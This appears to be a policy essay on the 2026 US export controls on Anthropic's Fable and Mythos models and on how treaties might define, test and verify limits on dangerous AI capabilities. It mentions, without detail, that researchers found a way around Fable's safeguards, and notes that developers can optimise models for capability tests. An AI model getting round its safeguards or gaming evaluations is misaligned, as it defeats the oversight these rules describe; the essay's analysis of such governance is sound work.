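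According to Freifeld, a Reuters reporter who saw the letter, Lutnick wrote that there was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or deploy the models. But the licence requirement applied to every country. It also covered foreigners inside the United States who were not permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's staff.

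The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, as saying that the workaround enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

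Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Although the rule was about foreigners, American customers lost access too, including some who were using Mythos to repair their own software.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the exemption did not mention Fable 5. For a few days, only Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, was available. This makes some sense because Mythos was going to a short list of known organisations, while Fable was open to anyone with an account.

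Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June after BIS reassessed the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had added a safeguard against the reported method. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about serious misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. Both models became available again on 1 July.

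The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and that such a letter, unlike a licence application, did not need review by other departments (S&P Global, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to all.

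The Commerce Department often uses such letters to tell a chipmaker that it needs a licence to supply a particular Chinese customer. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented and says it was unclear why only Anthropic had received one. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company, which led some people to suspect that the government was singling it out.

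### Is answering a prompt an export?

American export regulations define an export as sending an item out of the country. They also cover a "deemed export", which occurs when somebody in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign person there. The regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country, because the person could take the knowledge home.

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be controlling: the model's weights, any dangerous answers it gives, and any use of the model.

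| What happens | Is it an export or release? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic copies the weights to a server in Toronto | Yes, the weights leave the country |
| A Canadian engineer in San Francisco, not a permanent resident, studies the weights | Probably a deemed export |
| A user in Toronto asks for a design for controlled hacking software and gets it | The answer may be controlled technology |
| A user in Toronto asks the model to translate a letter | Only if any use of the model counts |

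Lutnick's order covered the last case as well as the others, and that is the hardest one to defend.

The government never had to set out its full argument in court, but lawyers have worked out what it would probably have been. Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries. Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence of the models' hacking ability gave BIS some factual basis for finding such a risk.

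The government would probably cite distillation to show that use of a model amounts to release of its technology. Distillation means training one model on another's answers to a very large number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. If enough answers can transfer much of a model's ability, an official could reasonably say that foreign customers receive the technology bit by bit.

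Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument far-fetched. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because a release has to reveal the technology. A Fable user sees only answers, not the weights or source code. The regulations also treat object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, more leniently than source code. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It would be odd to treat ordinary use of a model as a release because of the remote possibility of distillation, when actually delivering object code is not one.

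Distillation also doesn't explain why the order is so broad. Distilling a model takes a great many answers, so concern about it might justify limits on customers who send suspiciously large numbers of prompts. But a lawyer in Toronto who asks one question about a contract learns almost nothing about how Fable works.

BIS's past positions are a further difficulty for the government. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of software on an American server is not an export if the user receives no code or controlled technology. Companies have relied for years on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. An agency can change its position, but courts usually expect it to explain why.

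The theory that individual answers are technology is better supported. The law defines technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item. Hacking tools were added in 2013, for example, so a model's explanation of how to build one might count as an export of know-how, as an engineer's would. But Lutnick's letter did not name any controlled item that the models' answers would help somebody build, and it imposed the licence requirement on the models themselves. A control on dangerous answers would also not cover the translated letter.

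Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have claimed the exemption for published software, because so many people were using Fable. This objection is weaker because it is hard to reconcile with the main defence. If customers receive only answers and never the model, Anthropic has not really published the model to them.

The choice of a provision about military intelligence is also hard to reconcile with a worldwide ban. The government could point out that a Chinese officer can open an account in Canada under a false name, but the same reasoning would justify requiring a licence worldwide for almost any online service that a spy might find useful.

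On balance, the government had a sound basis for controlling the weights, an arguable one for controlling particular answers, and a poor one for controlling all use. This matters for any attempt to put frontier models into an existing category, because companies mostly supply them as services, while export law developed to control things that one party hands to another. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, asks whether rules built to control things can govern capabilities.

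### New danger or any danger?

Even if Congress gave BIS clear power over remote use, somebody would still have to decide which models need a licence. Hoefer describes two approaches. The government could control a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already do with other tools, or it could control any model that has a sensitive capability.

Anthropic relied on the first approach when it argued that other public models could find the same flaws. The 2025 rule also used it when it exempted closed models weaker than the best open ones. The history of encryption supports this approach, since the controls did little to keep strong encryption from foreigners who could get it elsewhere, and they cost American companies sales. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* similarly warns that strict controls on AI encourage buyers to switch to foreign alternatives and other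 countries to develop them.

The second approach is easier to administer, because an agency has to test only the model itself and not everything else available. It also lets officials act early, whereas a model may be copied while a government waits for proof that it is uniquely dangerous. But nearly every frontier model has some ability that an official could call sensitive, so this approach could eventually require licences for all of them. Kessler did not say in July which approach the government had taken, and the withdrawal notice is also unclear.

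### Since June

No judge has ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the company dropped the case after access returned. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. The government can therefore try the same legal theory again, and Kessler reminded companies in July that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

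Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The bill would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network, but it had not become law by early December. Critics of the June order cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacked this power, since the House would have had little reason to grant a power the bureau already had. This is decent evidence but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a bill to remove doubt.

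A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November covers remote use of chips. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, which let them use hardware they could not import. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

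The rule avoids the question that made the June order so doubtful. BIS attached the condition to the chips, which do cross a border when a data centre in Malaysia buys them, instead of declaring that renting a chip's computing power is an export. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) therefore finds that the rule narrows the old position on remote access without completely overturning it. The same technique would not work for Fable, because the model runs on a server in the United States and there is no shipment to attach a condition to.

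More controls on chips may follow. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding three bills to the annual defence bill. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, the three bills would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. These provisions also restrict access to hardware rather than to American models.

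The November rule deleted entry 4E091, so the American dual-use list no longer has an entry for the weights of frontier models. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could create a new one through its temporary category for items it has not yet classified, which it used for satellite-image software in 2020. With a published entry, every developer would at least know which technical features require a licence, but it would still be unclear whether use counts as export.

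The Wassenaar Arrangement does not appear to have listed AI models, and any member, including Russia, could block their addition. But governments can also adopt controls outside the arrangement. In 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan and several other countries adopted similar national controls on quantum computers, and they could do the same for model weights.

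## How could a category for dangerous AI capabilities be drawn?

A government that wants to control dangerous AI models, by licence or by treaty, first has to define which models it means. Older agreements defined what they covered in four ways. The Chemical Weapons Convention classifies a substance by its purpose, the protocol on blinding lasers classifies a weapon by the effect it was designed to have, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions lists physical features. Nuclear safeguards track the material that every bomb needs, and the closest equivalent for AI is the computing power used to train a model.

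No single method separates dangerous models from useful ones, so a combination would work better. States could use computing power to decide whom to inspect, capability tests to decide which models need safeguards, and purpose to decide what to forbid. Inspectors would still struggle to check a model's purpose, and governments would be reluctant to give up models that their armed forces want.

### Four lines, one model

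Suppose a company uses 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations to train a general model that is extremely good at finding flaws in software. A browser maker pays for access and uses the model to repair its own code. A government unit uses it in peacetime to prepare to shut down a neighbour's power grid. A criminal gang steals the weights and attacks hospitals. A small firm trains a specialised flaw-finding program with only 10²³ operations, and a weather service uses 10²⁶ operations to train a forecasting model that cannot hack anything. Rules based on a good category would stop the gang and the government unit, put some limits on the company and the small firm, and leave the browser maker and the weather service alone.

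A purpose test would forbid anyone to hold a model capable of serious hacking except for a permitted purpose. This handles most of the example well. But the number of copies proves little about purpose, so drafters would need other evidence, such as who has access, which networks the model can reach, and whether its owner keeps records. They would also have to agree on the permitted purposes, and many governments would want to include spying. A unit that has broken into a power grid to spy on it can shut it down later. A purpose test also would not cover carelessness, since a company with peaceful aims may guard its weights badly or publish them.

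The laser protocol's test would cover a model "specifically designed" to break into computers. It would not cover the company's model, because the engineers set out to make a model that programs well, but it may cover the small firm's program even if only companies testing their own networks buy it. Lasers were easier to classify because a blinding rifle and a rangefinder are different machines, whereas attacking software and repairing it both begin with finding the flaw. The test may also discourage engineers from looking for hacking abilities, because if they notice one and train the model to improve it, they have arguably begun to design for it.

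Drafters could follow the cluster munitions treaty and cover every model that is good at finding software flaws unless it met every condition on a list. The conditions might be, for example, that its weights must stay in a secured facility, only identified customers may use its hacking skills, and outside testers must have failed to get round its safeguards. The rule might accidentally cover a university's teaching tool. The safeguards could also fail in use, as the M85 bomblet's backup fuze did. Li, Zhu and Lyu, in *Toward Algorithmic Disarmament*, would likewise regulate model weights and the record of how developers trained them, but they propose a risk score that adds three weighted terms. A low figure in one term can then offset a high one in another, which the cluster munitions treaty avoids by requiring every condition.

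Nuclear inspectors count material because nobody can build a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium. A similar limit for AI, set at 10²⁶ training operations, would cover a large company's dangerous model, but it would also cover a weather service's harmless one and miss a small firm's dangerous one. It would also miss a gang that copied a model instead of training one. Copying a model's weights gives a thief the benefit of all the computing power used to train it, whereas a thief who copies the plans of a bomb still has to find the material.

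| Line | Covers | Misses | Wrongly covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The gang and the sabotage unit | Careless storage or release | Little, if states agree on permitted purposes |
| Designed effect | A program built for attacks | The company's general model | Tools for testing one's own network |
| Technical features | Capable models without the required safeguards | Safeguards that fail in use | Some teaching and research tools |
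| Computing power | The company's model, even before training ends | The small program and stolen copies | The weather model |

National lawmakers face a similar choice between regulating the uses of AI and regulating the models themselves. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that supporters of regulating uses want to leave developers free to experiment, while supporters of regulating models want to spare users the burden of compliance. It finds serious objections to both approaches and warns that rules on uses can be just as onerous as rules on models.

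The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a general definition, which determines what is illegal, with schedules of chemicals, which determine where inspectors routinely go. For AI, computing power could serve the same purpose as the schedules. It is a poor measure of danger, but it lets a government act before there is a model to test.

### A treaty based on computing power

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute offer a full draft treaty built around such a limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their main concern is superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, rather than hacking. They think superintelligence could wipe out humanity.

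Under a draft by Scher and colleagues, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any AI training run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is a hundred times lower than the one in the American export rule of January 2025. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach it in about 28 hours. Some existing models took more than that to train, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ operations) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). People could keep using current models but could not train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

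The limit would not remove a flaw-finding model that the company in the example had already trained, but it would stop a larger successor, at least for a time. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The draft therefore also restricts research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify.

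Those restrictions would face constitutional obstacles in the United States. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms, though not its weights. It also considers classifying AI research a classic prior restraint, an order that stops speech before publication, which American courts rarely allow. The encryption cases of the 1990s ended before the courts settled how far the First Amendment protects code.

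An appendix to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, links the draft to existing agreements. One is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which leaves the details of inspections to agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The draft suggests that its AI thresholds, which it describes as best guesses, might also be kept out of the treaty itself. The fate of the 400-gram limit of 1868 is a good reason to do so. But the nuclear treaty lets five states keep their weapons, while the AI draft would hold the United States and China to the same training limits as everyone else. Their privilege would be to run the agreement as the first members of its executive council.

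A treaty under which states give up useful technology also needs some way to end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) found that none of the earlier agreements examined, including the Biological Weapons Convention, the ABM Treaty and the Paris climate agreement, names the conditions under which the whole treaty lapses. They deal mainly with withdrawal by a single state.

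Finke would judge an exit condition by how accurately it reflects the danger, how easily states can verify it, how much sovereignty it preserves and whether it has worked before. These standards conflict. Everyone can verify a fixed expiry date, but companies that expect the limit to lapse can use the time to prepare to expand. A council of experts might assess the danger better, but governments may disagree with its judgement and dislike being bound by it. Finke recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for what follows.

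States could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, compared with six months in the cluster munitions treaty. The four months are based on the shortest time taken to build a frontier data centre so far, so that members would have time to respond if an outsider started to catch up. A short notice period reassures a government that fears outsiders, but it also lets a member that wants to race ahead leave quickly and lawfully.

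### Testing what a model can do

Gupta and Reddie think computing power matters but object to using it instead of defining the harm. When the Commerce Department abandoned its 2025 rule, it cited burdens on industry and diplomacy and did not show that the dangers had gone. In December 2025 the US government let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 chips in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie argue that the controls turned into a commercial negotiation because nobody had specified what they were supposed to prevent.

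Their technical objection is that a limit on computing power overlooks specialised systems. They cite Zhousidun, a Chinese data set for training software to recognise radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Such software does not need a frontier model.

The category would rely on continuous tests of dangerous abilities, each specifying the data, the measure of success, the operating conditions and the hardware. For a model that finds software flaws, testers would supply faulty programs in a sealed environment and record how often and how quickly the model produced a working attack, with and without access to the source code. Testing knowledge alone would not be enough, because a model may know the ingredients of a nerve agent without being able to plan its production. CAISI, a US government centre for AI standards, would run the tests, and the results would change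 the thresholds for export controls.

This approach measures the ability that worries people, and it would cover the small firm's program. But it has the same measurement problem that made failure rates a poor basis for the cluster munitions treaty. Suppose a model falls into the category if it solves at least 50 of 100 sealed problems. A model that solves half of such problems on average will score at most 40 or at least 60 about one time in twenty by chance. Better hacking tools might also raise its score without any change to its weights. Gupta and Reddie concede that developers can optimise for a test, and that whoever runs the tests gains power. They want evaluators to be independent of the companies and outside researchers to be able to challenge the choice of tests.

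### Checking compliance

Inspectors could most easily check a limit on computing power, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips from a concentrated supply chain. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, governments would locate existing chips through sales records, compulsory reports, power use, intelligence and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. The draft would ban clusters larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips until engineers had developed tamper-resistant devices that could distinguish training from ordinary use.

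The allowance of 16 chips is well chosen for preventing large training runs. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 16 chips running nonstop would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, though they would pass 10²², where the duty to seek approval begins, in about a week. But the allowance does little to stop someone from running a finished model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits in the memory of 13 H100s, so a gang that stole such a model could run it without breaking the chip limit.

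Purpose is much harder to check. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that inspectors would have trouble telling harmless AI activity from dangerous activity. Chips do the same kind of work whether a model is repairing a browser or preparing to attack one. Records of customers' requests would help, but they contain trade secrets, and a foreign inspector who reads about an unrepaired flaw learns how to exploit it.

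*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that rules can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. An auditor could check whether a company had run the required tests and secured its weights. This is easier than judging the purpose of every request, and it reveals fewer secrets. The audit would not prove that the tests had found every dangerous capability.

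Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* compares AI with nuclear disarmament and predicts that arms control will fail without a way to verify compliance. Verification does not have to depend on goodwill. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Finke describes a stronger arrangement, but does not assume that states will build it. Members would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and could halt development by withholding them. A government that used AI for its own defence would therefore be giving a rival the power to halt its AI development.

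### What makes weapons rules last

Even a clear and verifiable rule needs support from governments. Watts divides weapons into those that tolerate regulation and those that resist it. Crootof listed traits that successful bans tend to share, including that the weapon was ineffective, that armies had another way to do the same job, and that the ban was clear and narrow. In the 2022 CNAS study, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible people find it, then consider whether a limit is practical. In 2024, Akash Wasil and colleagues compared nuclear, chemical, biological and export-control agreements and drew lessons about verification, the balance of power between members and adapting to new technology.

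These theories rest on few cases. They can also be circular, because a scholar who sees a ban collapse may conclude in hindsight that the weapon must have been valuable. They still help show which rules for AI would be hardest to sustain.

Frontier models have high military value. CIGI describes a January 2026 Pentagon memo calling for AI agents in everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". It also cites press reports that American forces relied on Anthropic's Claude in Iran hours after the Pentagon had blacklisted the company. The Pentagon is unlikely to give up such models, but it might give up things it doesn't need, as it did with blinding lasers. An army gains little when a company publishes a model that can attack its networks, or stores the weights where a rival can steal them. Militaries would therefore accept a rule on storage and release more easily than a ban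 on possession. Companies that publish their weights as a business strategy, including several in China, would still resist the limits on release.

The small number of leading developers makes an agreement easier to start, at least for now. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the limit elsewhere, someone else would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. The two governments could therefore start an agreement themselves, but they would soon need other governments to join.

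A limit of 10²⁴ operations is as definite as the 400-gram limit, but it has about as little to do with the harm. A test of hacking ability is more relevant but easier to dispute.

Campaigners also have no visible victims to point to. Cluster munitions had injured children for decades before the Oslo process, but the worst dangers people fear from frontier AI have not happened. Still, tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The campaign against blinding lasers succeeded without battlefield victims, but the Pentagon could do without those weapons.

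### Is a model too different from a weapon?

Scott Wallsten's *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Technology Policy Institute) argues that AI does not fit templates made for other dangerous technologies because its abilities grow quickly, it has uses almost everywhere, and copying it costs almost nothing. These differences weaken some kinds of rules more than others.

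Copying is the most serious problem for a treaty on dangerous AI capabilities. Once a company has published a model's weights, inspectors cannot recover every copy. Defenders of a treaty can reply that governments could regulate storage and release beforehand, and that running thousands of copies still takes many chips. This addresses the fear of very large campaigns, but a criminal gang needs only one copy. An AI treaty would therefore have to rely mainly on controls before release, whereas the cluster munitions treaty could rely on states to destroy stockpiles years after building them.

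Another problem is that the ability to find flaws, unlike a cluster bomb, has civilian value, mainly because it lets people repair those flaws. The chemical weapons treaty shows that a purpose test can protect civilian uses, such as treating water with chlorine. That precedent does not support the 10²⁴ limit, which would also stop the weather service. Scher and colleagues accept the loss of useful AI because they think a race to superintelligence is more dangerous. A government that worries about hacking but not extinction would have much less reason to accept that loss.

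Weapons treaties bind states, but companies develop most frontier models. States can pass their treaty duties on to companies, and inspectors already visit commercial factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The US government also has some power over American developers. In June 2026 it restricted Anthropic's models and, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. OpenAI had proposed a federal framework that month in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), citing concerns about cyber attacks, biological misuse and autonomy. However, the governments best placed to restrain the leading companies also want those companies to stay ahead.

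Treaties change slowly compared with AI models. States took twenty months after the Salisbury poisoning to agree to list the Novichok agents, whereas Anthropic announced three successive versions of its strongest model between April and November 2026. Negotiators can reduce this problem by writing a broad definition, which covers new dangers before anyone lists them, and letting a technical body revise the numerical limits. Scher and colleagues would also limit how many states must agree to a change. This would make revision faster, but it would bind other members to limits they did not choose.

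A nerve agent shell is always made deliberately, but the company in the example did not set out to build a hacking model. A rule can deal with that by attaching duties to test results, whatever the developer intended. Abilities that nobody has found yet are harder to regulate. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* reports that several laboratories recently added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models might help novices develop chemical or biological weapons. A treaty could require such safeguards until tests had ruled out the danger. Developers could then no longer avoid the rule by not testing, though many harmless models would carry unnecessary safeguards.

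### Who could decide?

Some institution would have to revise the thresholds and settle doubtful cases, and UN members disagree about how far the UN should lead. In late November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, while Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42. The Kommersant article also reports that the full Assembly would consider the text in December.

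The text supports a role for the UN in convening talks on civilian AI. The United States said the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. The European Union objected that it was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before substantive talks there. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural. Cuba wanted developing countries to have a meaningful part in setting the rules.

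Seventy-nine votes is about two-fifths of the UN's members, and the resolution on autonomous weapons had received 163 that autumn. The comparison is weak evidence about a future treaty, because the Russian draft does not cover military AI and several opponents objected mostly to procedure. It does point to a practical problem with limiting a forum to either military or civilian AI. The flaw-finding model is a civilian product that can threaten international security, so either forum would cover only part of the subject.

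The Security Council could deal with both parts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, briefed it on AI in September 2026. Resolution 1540 is a precedent for imposing duties on every state without negotiating a treaty. But any of the five permanent members, which include the United States, China and Russia, could veto such a resolution.

Much therefore depends on the United States and China. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in September that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. But Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for an agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected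 from reality".

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Satisfying both sides would be hard. Scher and colleagues say their draft would give up the American lead, but a Chinese negotiator could object that American companies would keep the stronger models they trained before the limit took effect.
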